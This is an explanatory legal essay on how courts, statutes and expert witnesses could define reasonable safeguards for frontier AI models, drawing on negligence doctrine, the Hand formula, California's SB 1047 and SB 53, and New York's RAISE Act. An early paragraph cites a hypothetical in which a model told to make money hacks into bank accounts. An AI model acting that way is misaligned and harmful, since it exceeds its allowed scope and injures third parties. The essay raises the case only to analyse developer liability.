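# Whether expert evidence could define reasonable safeguards for frontier AI models

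## What does a duty to use reasonable safeguards ask a court to decide?

A duty to use reasonable safeguards is a legal obligation to take the precautions that a careful person or company would take in the same circumstances. In artificial intelligence, it mainly concerns the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The duty can come from tort law (the law under which injured people sue those who harmed them), a statute or a contract. The phrase doesn't specify the precautions, so someone has to identify them, and in court that person usually relies on expert witnesses.

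A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a model from causing harm. Before release, a developer can run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which might test whether the model can help a novice write a computer worm. After release, the developer can monitor use with software that scans requests and answers and flags suspicious ones, so that staff can cut off the accounts responsible. It can also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls.

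Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three scenarios in which missing safeguards could lead to a lawsuit. In the first, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a worm, which escapes through a hole in the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking carefully how criminals might use it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that existing tort law already makes the developer liable in all three cases, but they note that there is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

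### Where safeguards fit in a negligence claim

The usual tort claim is negligence, which Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, summarizes as "undue carelessness". Its four elements are duty, breach, causation and injury. The injured person has to show that the claim is more than 50 percent likely to be true.

Duty means the defendant owed care to the person who got hurt. Defendants seldom contest it, because modern courts recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. Duty is harder to establish when the harm comes from a third party's misuse. Some courts have refused to hold gun makers liable for shootings the makers could foresee, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could split over AI in the same way.

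Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer may argue that no extra safeguard would have prevented the injury. The injury must also be real and of a kind that the law compensates, typically bodily harm or property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

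The remaining element is breach, defined as "the failure to meet the standard of care" in a quotation in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024). This is the model instruction that the state's judges read to juries. The standard of care is the level of care against which a court measures the defendant's conduct, so whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable depends on whether the developer met that standard. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article on tracing fault in AI systems, treats design choices such as how brittle or robust the safeguards are, whether there is human oversight and which training constraints are used as concrete evidence of whether the developer took reasonable care.

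Statutes and contracts can drop some of the other elements. In Choi's example, the police can ticket a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, but no one can sue the driver for negligence. A legislature could likewise let a regulator fine a developer for poor safeguards before anyone is harmed, though the fine would still depend on what counts as poor.

The ordinary standard of care is reasonable care, and it is objective. A court asks what a reasonably prudent developer would have known, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. The reasonable person is also more careful than the average person. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, observes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. For the same reason, a developer cannot excuse itself by showing that its safeguards matched those of its competitors if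 the whole industry lags behind, though industry custom counts as evidence (discussed in a later section). However, Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. This limit could matter a good deal for AI safety, because many of the techniques are new.

Choi warns that reasonableness works well where people share norms about how to behave, as they do about driving, but less well where practitioners disagree. The long effort to define "reasonable" software development has produced sharply divided factions and little evidence that any one approach is safer than another.

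### Rules, standards and who fills them in

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. In Rane's example, a ban on driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessively high speed in bad weather is a standard. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or jury decides what a standard requires after somebody has acted.

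Rules typically take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to interpret, both for the people who must obey them and for the court that applies them. To write a rule about monitoring, a legislature would have to decide now which models need it, what share of dangerous requests it must catch and how fast staff must respond. A standard of "reasonable safeguards" postpones those decisions, so the developer has to guess, before release, what a court will say after an accident. The duty therefore creates a need for expertise both when the developer chooses its safeguards and when a court reviews the choice.

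A standard is useful in a fast-moving field because nobody has to rewrite it every time the technology changes. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort suit can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. Developers may therefore wait a long time for court decisions on what was reasonable, and those decisions may concern models that nobody uses any more.

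A legislature or regulator can define reasonable safeguards in advance, at least in part. If a statute forbids a well-defined act, as traffic laws do, a court may treat a violation as proof of unreasonable conduct (negligence per se). No single federal standard of care exists for AI. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, courts will probably assemble one from industry practices, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, similarly predict that experts in tort cases will use published AI standards to support their opinions, but that courts are unlikely to let those standards define the duty.

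Where no statute supplies the answer, the judge and jury each decide part of it. In California, the judge formulates the standard of care as a question of law, and the jury applies it to the facts if reasonable minds might differ about the result. Steenson (2023) quotes the same division from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute. The judge's formulation is rarely more precise than "a reasonably prudent person under like circumstances", so the jury supplies almost all the content. In a trial without a jury, the judge performs both tasks. If the duty comes from a contract with an arbitration clause, they go instead to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties appoint.

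### The Hand formula

The best-known way to decide whether it was reasonable to leave out a precaution comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew were moving barges in New York Harbor when a row of them broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the attendant who should have been on board had left 21 hours earlier.

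In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended depends on three variables: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned from facts that anyone could follow, such as the short January days, the busy wartime harbour and an attendant's need to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The Restatement, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, names much the same factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

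Most safeguards lower a risk without removing it. The useful comparison is therefore between what a safeguard costs and the harm that it avoids on average, and a precaution is due when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

In an invented case, a frontier developer releases a model without a monitoring system that would have cost $20 million. A criminal uses the model to build a worm that does $10 billion of damage, and the victims sue. Both sides accept these figures. The victims' expert, relying on trials in which monitoring caught most simulated attackers, testifies that it would have cut the probability of such an attack by 1 percentage point. That makes monitoring worth 0.01 × $10 billion, or $100 million, five times its cost. The developer's expert replies that a determined criminal would have moved to another company's model, and puts the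 reduction at 0.01 of a percentage point. That makes monitoring worth 0.0001 × $10 billion, or $1 million, a twentieth of its cost. The developer was negligent if the court accepts the first estimate but not if it accepts the second.

The break-even point is $20 million divided by $10 billion, which is 0.2 of a percentage point, or one chance in 500. The jury only has to decide whether the true figure is above or below that. Experts can disagree by a factor of a hundred without affecting the verdict if the cost falls outside the range of benefits their estimates imply. If monitoring had cost $500,000, even the estimate from the developer's expert would have justified it, and at $200 million even the estimate from the victims' expert would not have.

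Their disagreement also affects causation. Suppose the chance of such an attack without monitoring was 1.2 percent. On the victims' figure, monitoring would have stopped about five in six attacks, well above the 50 percent that a plaintiff needs. On the developer's figure, it would have stopped fewer than one in a hundred.

Hand came to doubt that courts could do this arithmetic. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that the cost of care is the only one of the three quantities that anyone can ever estimate, and often not even that. He said that statistics on probability are never available. He called such equations "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor decides a given case. California's basic jury instruction on care does not include the formula. Under that instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard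 of Care*, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

Still, the formula identifies the probability as the thing in dispute in the invented case, as Hand thought it might. Jurors in 1944 could have judged for themselves whether a crowded harbour was dangerous, but few jurors have any sense of how much a monitoring system reduces the risk of a cyberattack. Under California's instruction on conflicting experts, reproduced in Forms Workflow's *221. Conflicting Expert Testimony*, jurors weigh each opinion against the others, examine the reasons and facts behind it, and may compare the experts' qualifications. They get no other help in choosing between 1 and 0.01.

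### Four roles for expert evidence

Expert evidence is opinion testimony from a witness whose knowledge or experience qualifies them to help the court on a technical matter. The claim that it could "define" reasonable safeguards can mean at least four things: a court may hear the evidence, the evidence may be enough for a finding of breach, the law may require it for such a finding, or it may settle the matter. California's rules distinguish these meanings fairly clearly.

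The judge decides whether expert testimony is admissible. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony* (2025), the subject must be far enough beyond common experience for an expert to help, and the judge excludes opinions that are speculative or unsupported by the material the expert relies on. An expert who merely asserted that monitoring was "reasonable" would risk having that testimony excluded, because an opinion "is worth no more than the reasons upon which it rests". But the judge does not choose between competing experts, so if both witnesses in the invented case can give proper grounds for their figures, the jury hears both.

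The evidence the jury has heard may then be enough to find a breach. Jurors may believe all, part or none of an expert's testimony, and may base their decision on it. If they found the victims' expert convincing, they could hold the developer negligent on that testimony, even if another qualified witness had estimated the benefit to be a hundred times lower.

In some cases the law goes further and requires an expert. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 501. Standard of Care for Health Care Professionals* (2025) covers claims against doctors, in which jurors usually have to determine the standard of care from expert testimony alone. Plaintiffs in any professional negligence case generally need an expert to establish the standard, its breach and causation. There is a narrow exception for mistakes that a layperson can recognise unaided, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a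 patient. Whether courts would also require expert testimony in cases against frontier developers is an open question. Choi suggests that courts might do well to borrow medicine's customary-care standard, which judges professionals by the accepted practice of their field. A later section discusses that proposal.

Expert evidence rarely settles the matter. In a Californian malpractice case, an expert's testimony on the standard of care is conclusive if no one contradicts it. In other kinds of case, the jury may reject uncontradicted expert testimony, so long as it does not act arbitrarily. A Californian appeal court held in 1999 that the jury may do so even when the testimony comes from the plaintiff's expert and the defendant has called no opposing witness. The Ninth Circuit's *2.14 [Expert] Opinion Testimony*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, likewise allows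 jurors to accept or reject an expert's opinion. So in an ordinary negligence suit, the jury could find for the developer even if a safety researcher testified, without contradiction, that a careful developer would have installed monitoring.

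## Why did critics say the "reasonable care" duty in California's SB 1047 could not be applied?

In 2024 California's legislature tried to impose a statutory duty of reasonable care on frontier developers. Critics said nobody could apply it because AI safety had no settled tests or practices against which to measure a developer's care. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No court ever had to interpret it, which leaves the arguments that lawmakers, developers and business groups made while the legislature was redrafting the bill.

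State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill that February. In its final form, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

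### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The duty was originally closer to a demand for proof of safety. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 version required a developer to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to enable harms of this kind. If it couldn't, it had to put safeguards in place and implement all "covered guidance", which included safety practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". The March draft would therefore have made expert consensus part of the legal duty.

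By 5 June, the bill no longer referred to academic and nonprofit experts. The California Legislature's June 2024 text kept only government guidance and industry best practices, including what developers of comparable models were doing. It also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A further version followed later that month, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Every developer of a covered model now needed a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to "implement reasonable safeguards" before release.

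Opponents continued to treat the "reasonable care" duty as a demand for certainty. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), they commonly claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could end in catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible". They were right, but the bill did not require it.

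On 15 August, Wiener's amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin (2024) explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. The overview's reasons were that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law.

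Under "reasonable assurance", an expert witness would have had to say how confident anyone could be that the model was safe. "Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct, and a developer can take every precaution known to the field and still be unsure what its model can do. Brookings expected the change from assurance to care to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. But that certainty covers only the legal test, and old cases about barges and icy roads give a court little help in deciding whether a developer tested a model for long enough.

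### What the final bill required

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it with reasonable cybersecurity measures, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked as intended, would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would therefore have been the first to decide what reasonable care required.

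Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It then had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Throughout, it had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards.

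The bill let the state's Attorney General sue over a violation. Developers faced civil penalties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the cap rose to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million.

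The California Legislature listed injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) as a separate remedy for any violation, available even before critical harm was imminent. Brookings described the amended bill as allowing the Attorney General to sue only once such harm had happened or was imminent, which is roughly right about penalties but wrong about injunctions. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a release because the developer's safeguards fell short of reasonable care, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Calvin pointed out that existing California law allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Even so, the state would have needed experts who could testify that safeguards were inadequate without an accident to point to.

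Annual audits would have raised the same question. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to assess its compliance with all these duties, including those of reasonable care.

The bill also gave courts four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive". The first two were the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it. The third was whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, in both quality and implementation. The fourth was the quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks of critical harm.

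A court could have decided whether a developer followed its protocol largely from internal records and employee testimony. The other considerations required judging quality, which few judges or jurors could have done without an expert. The comparison with other developers would at least have given the expert a benchmark, but only a few companies build such models, and the public would have seen only redacted versions of their protocols. Because the comparison was not conclusive, a developer whose protocol matched its rivals' could still have lost, as in an ordinary negligence case.

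SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific components of developers' duties, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A nine-member board, including one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, had to approve the guidance. But the penalties applied to violations from 1 January 2026, so developers could have spent up to a year under the duty before the first guidance was issued.

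### The missing science and guidance

The best-known version of the objection came from Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. She said the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist, and based their liability on it. For example, she said developers had no standardized evaluation that could reliably show whether a system was able to cause a critical harm. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, joined the opposition and gave the lack of technical standards as a reason.

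Lofgren overstated what the bill required on guidance. The June text required developers to implement it, but by late July the bill required them only to "consider" it, as did the final version. A developer that looked for NIST guidance and found none would not have broken the law. Her point about evaluations is harder to answer. If two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it could help someone build a weapon, an expert can testify that the developer ran tests but will struggle to show that a careful developer would have run better ones.

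She also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, which is a doubt about the probability of harm in the Hand formula. A plaintiff's expert witness would need to answer both this doubt and her complaint about evaluations, which concerns how well anyone can measure a safeguard's effect.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied four days later that relevant standards did exist, at least in outline. NIST had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the largest developers had promised, first to the White House and then at an international summit in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The bill referred to guidance and best practices without fixing their content so that the duty could develop along with the field. He argued that lawmakers would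 never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards.

The draft and the promises weaken the claim that a court would have had nothing to go on. A developer that had publicly promised to test for dangerous capabilities, then released a model without doing so, would have had trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. But a promise to test doesn't establish how thorough the tests must be or what result should stop a release, and cases about a developer that tested badly would depend on those questions. Wiener's "never" was also too strong. Standards can be clear enough to use long before they are completely clear, and within two weeks the head of a leading developer guessed when that might happen.

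### Judging a safety plan before and after a catastrophe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised a similar worry in July but drew a different conclusion. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The version then before the Assembly let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety protocol even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic wrote that this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research".

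Anthropic argued from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow. The first time they applied it to a product launch, they found many ambiguities in what they had written. Anthropic therefore saw a substantial risk that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

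Anthropic proposed requiring every developer to publish a safety protocol and letting each choose what went in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly make sure that companies published their protocols and didn't misrepresent whether they were following them. It could also act against imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care". A developer would share liability if its protocol was weaker than best practices or relevant standards required, and that weakness played a material part in causing the harm.

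Anthropic would have let a court judge the quality of a safety plan, in practice with the help of experts, but only after a catastrophe. It objected to an agency making much the same judgment in advance. In its letter, Anthropic defended this distinction mainly by arguing that developers understand their models better than officials do and need room to experiment, and that early rules could lock the whole industry into poor practices. A mistaken verdict does less damage than a mistaken rule because it binds only one developer.

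A catastrophe also narrows the technical question. In the invented case from the previous section, a criminal uses a model to build a worm. Before release, an official would have had to decide whether the developer's monitoring was good enough against every kind of attacker. After the attack, experts can read the records of the criminal's requests and test whether a better monitor would have flagged them, which helps a great deal in establishing causation.

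It helps much less with breach. A court has to judge the developer by what a careful developer would have known and done at the time of release, which the worm doesn't change. If experts could not have described good monitoring in 2024, a 2027 trial about a 2024 release would still lack that standard, and jurors who know what happened may rely on hindsight instead. Anthropic's test depends on best practices existing by the time someone needs to apply them. The company expected them to emerge as developers published and revised their protocols, which may happen, but a catastrophe could come first.

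A developer has to decide before release what a court would later accept, so Anthropic's proposal moves the early judgment from a state agency to the developer's own staff. Brookings thought that restricting suits to harm that was imminent or had already occurred significantly weakened the bill's power to protect the public, and liability imposed after mass casualties can't help the people who were killed.

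The August amendments made some of the changes Anthropic wanted. They removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, an agency that would have set standards. They also restricted penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk and added the considerations for judging reasonable care. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. The letter, Anthropic's second titled *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), still objected to two ways of enforcing the duty before harm occurred. The Attorney General could seek injunctions, and auditors would have to measure compliance with requirements that included the phrase "reasonable care". Amodei thought the audits could either produce well-defined standards or distract from safety, depending on how well the state ran them.

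He also saw the immaturity of the science as an argument for the bill. If a developer's liability depends on the quality of its protocol, the developer has a reason to pay for research into what makes a protocol good. On this view, the duty would help create the expertise that Lofgren thought had to exist first. Amodei suggested that detailed rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years (between August 2026 and August 2027).

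### Vagueness, and the duty that already existed

Business groups objected to the phrase "reasonable care". Before the final vote, a coalition of trade associations sent legislators the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which asked whether releasing a model could ever be "reasonable" if the developer could not completely rule out someone later using it to cause a critical harm. The coalition compared the bill to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and holding the designer automatically liable if somebody did.

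The comparison doesn't fit the bill's final text. The bill would have prohibited release only where the risk was unreasonable, and it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety, so a careful developer would not have been liable merely because harm occurred. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that arose when someone combined the model with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

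The coalition's question does raise a difficulty when the possible harm is very large. In the invented worm case, the break-even point for the monitoring system was one chance in 500. If the possible loss were instead a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a hundred times as much, the break-even point would fall to one chance in 50,000. The decision about the safeguard would become easier, because almost any real effect would justify its cost, but the decision to release the model would become harder. The court would have to weigh the loss of everything useful the model could do if released against a probability far too small for anyone to measure. Expert witnesses could offer estimates, but these would rest heavily on personal judgment.

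Supporters of the bill replied more generally that the duty already existed. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that tort law already obliges AI developers to be reasonably careful not to let their products hurt people. In their view, SB 1047 mostly clarified how to meet an existing standard. The Senate Judiciary Committee had likewise listed as existing law the section of California's Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. If the phrase is too vague to apply to frontier models, it is also too vague for an ordinary negligence suit, and courts can't refuse to decide such a suit just because the science is still developing.

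Defeating the bill would therefore not spare developers from an undefined duty, though that doesn't mean courts would apply the duty well. The bill would also have added a good deal to tort law. Under tort law, an injured person generally has to sue, but SB 1047 would have let the state enforce the duty itself, sometimes before anyone was hurt. It is also unsettled how far developers are liable in tort for a criminal's misuse of their models, and Anthropic thought the bill would strengthen the law on this point. The company argued that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop, but that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

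Kohler and Klaus also reported the critics' view that annual audits would lock in practices before the field had matured and base liability on "nonexistent best practices". They replied that independent assessment could help flexible standards develop and so clarify the existing tort duty. Amodei had made a similar argument about liability. If a legal duty can help create the missing standards, as both arguments imply, the first few developers subject to that duty would bear most of the uncertainty.

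### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. It could therefore miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, while applying "stringent standards" to even the most basic functions of large ones. He did not argue that reasonable care was impossible to apply, and never mentioned the phrase. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that safety protocols must be adopted.

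Newsom partly agreed with Lofgren. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was then working on guidance. Lofgren welcomed the veto in a statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and repeated that a framework for AI risk should rest on empirical data. But the veto mostly concerned the lack of evidence about which models are dangerous, which is a different problem from the lack of agreement about which safeguards count as reasonable care.

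Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. The legislature drew on it for SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which Newsom signed that September. In a July 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

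SB 53 avoids much of that choice by requiring disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish, and comply with, a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, but the law does not prescribe what the safeguards should be. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

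Under SB 53, an expert witness would compare what a developer did with the framework it had published, whereas under SB 1047 the witness might have had to say whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The comparison can still be technical, for instance if the framework promises a certain kind of test and the parties dispute whether the developer ran it properly. But a developer could comply with SB 53 by faithfully following a weak framework, provided that the framework covers the required topics. This is close to what Anthropic had proposed for the period before any harm, but SB 53 omits the special liability rule that Anthropic proposed for afterwards.

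The California Legislature declared in the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would depend on disclosure and also on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it did not define due care.

New York made a similar retreat within a single bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write and follow safety protocols. It also included a prohibition close to the one in SB 1047, forbidding them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from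 $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In both states, someone who wants to show that a developer's safeguards were unreasonable, and not merely different from the published ones, still has to rely on other law, chiefly tort law.

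## Does a court need experts to agree before it can find a breach?

The objection that SB 1047's critics raised applies equally to an ordinary negligence suit. Set out in steps, it is:

1. A vague duty such as "reasonable safeguards" gets its content from expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among qualified people about what the duty requires.
2. AI safety experts have reached no such consensus.
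3. The duty therefore has no content that a court could apply, so no court can find that a developer breached it.

In American negligence law, courts generally don't need experts to agree before finding a breach. So even if AI safety experts agreed on nothing, that alone generally wouldn't prevent a court from finding one. A later section covers how far these experts do agree.

### Choosing between experts

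In 1993, the California Supreme Court said that where no statute sets the standard, jurors must decide "what the unformulated standard is of reasonable conduct" (quoted in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, 2025). Experts can help jurors decide this, but the experts don't have to agree first.

According to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2023), a judge should not normally tell jurors to accept all the testimony of whichever expert seems more credible. Jurors can accept one expert's account of how an attack happened and another's view of what would have stopped it.

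The same notes quote a 2022 appeal decision about medical causation that helps defendants. The court held that a party without the burden of proof may call experts who merely suggest other possible causes, or who testify that the cause is uncertain. If courts treat safeguards the same way, a developer's expert could testify that nobody knows how much monitoring helps. That might persuade jurors that the plaintiff's case is no more than 50 percent likely to be true. The plaintiff would then lose for lack of proof, but another plaintiff with better evidence could still win under the same duty.

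### The tugs without radios

The best-known case on industry custom concerned a precaution that only part of the industry took. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them the next day off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank with its cargo.

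The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts at ten every morning and evening. That evening's forecast predicted "fresh to strong" winds, but neither tug received it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and these sets were out of order.

Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, concluded that a prudent master who heard the more severe forecast would have taken shelter. Four other tows had gone into the breakwater that afternoon, and the masters who testified had heard only the milder morning forecast. Hand valued the decisions to shelter as the "opinion of impartial experts", because the masters had formed that opinion on the spot and acted on it. The four decisions were not fully independent, since three of the tows were partly following the first.

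Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand answered that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that courts must decide what is required and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The appeal court held both the tugs' owner and the owner of the barges, which had leaked and whose pumps had failed, liable.

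Hand's remark about universal disregard went further than the case needed, because he found "no custom at all" on radios. Some tugs had them and others did not. He wrote that when some people in a business have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right "and the others too slack". The industry may have been less divided than he suggested. Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary of the 1931 trial decision, mentions testimony that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried radios. That figure may include many radios that masters brought themselves, whereas Hand was interested in which owners supplied them.

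Strictly, the judges held the tugs unseaworthy, and no jury took part. But courts have since applied Hand's reasoning to negligence in many industries, and they treat custom as evidence of reasonable care. Plaintiffs can use custom to show that a precaution was practical, as in a 1982 New York case about shatterproof glass in shower doors, and defendants can use it to show that they were careful. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom deserves weight largely because it reflects what an industry has learned over time. AI is a young field, so they think its customs should count for less.

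*The T.J. Hooper* shows that a court can find a breach when practitioners disagree about what to do. The case is less helpful when experts disagree about whether a precaution works. Judge Learned Hand thought the benefit of a radio was obvious because it was cheap, fairly reliable, and gave crews forecasts they could not get any other way. Few jurors could find the benefit of a system that scans millions of conversations for signs of an attack as obvious.

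### Disagreement as a reason for care

Disagreement about whether a safeguard works can still be a reason to install it. In the invented worm case, a monitoring system cost $20 million. The victims' expert put its benefit at $100 million and the developer's expert put it at $1 million. Suppose the developer had heard both opinions before release and couldn't tell which was right. If *q* is the probability it gave to the higher figure, the monitoring was worth on average

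*q* × $100 million + (1 − *q*) × $1 million.

That exceeds $20 million when *q* is above 19/99, or about 19 percent. A developer that gave the more worried expert at least a one-in-five chance of being right should therefore have paid for the monitoring.

On this reasoning, the victims could prove breach by showing that a careful developer would have taken the higher estimate seriously, even if they couldn't prove that the estimate was correct. Developers still wouldn't have to adopt every safeguard that somebody recommends, because a careful developer could give a lone researcher's unsupported estimate far less than 19 percent weight.

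Causation would be harder to prove. If the higher figure has a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance that monitoring would have stopped the attack is only about 17 percent. The victims would need further evidence, such as records of the criminal's requests, to raise that chance above 50 percent.

### Breach of a statute

A legislature can also supply the standard, whether or not experts agree with it. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court borrows a standard of conduct from a statute or regulation and presumes that anyone who violated it was negligent. As the Judicial Council of California sets out the Californian version, four things must be true:

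- The defendant violated the law.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury was of a kind that the law was meant to prevent.
- The victim belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two points and the judge the last two. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the violation was justified or excused. But obeying the law does not prove that a defendant was careful.

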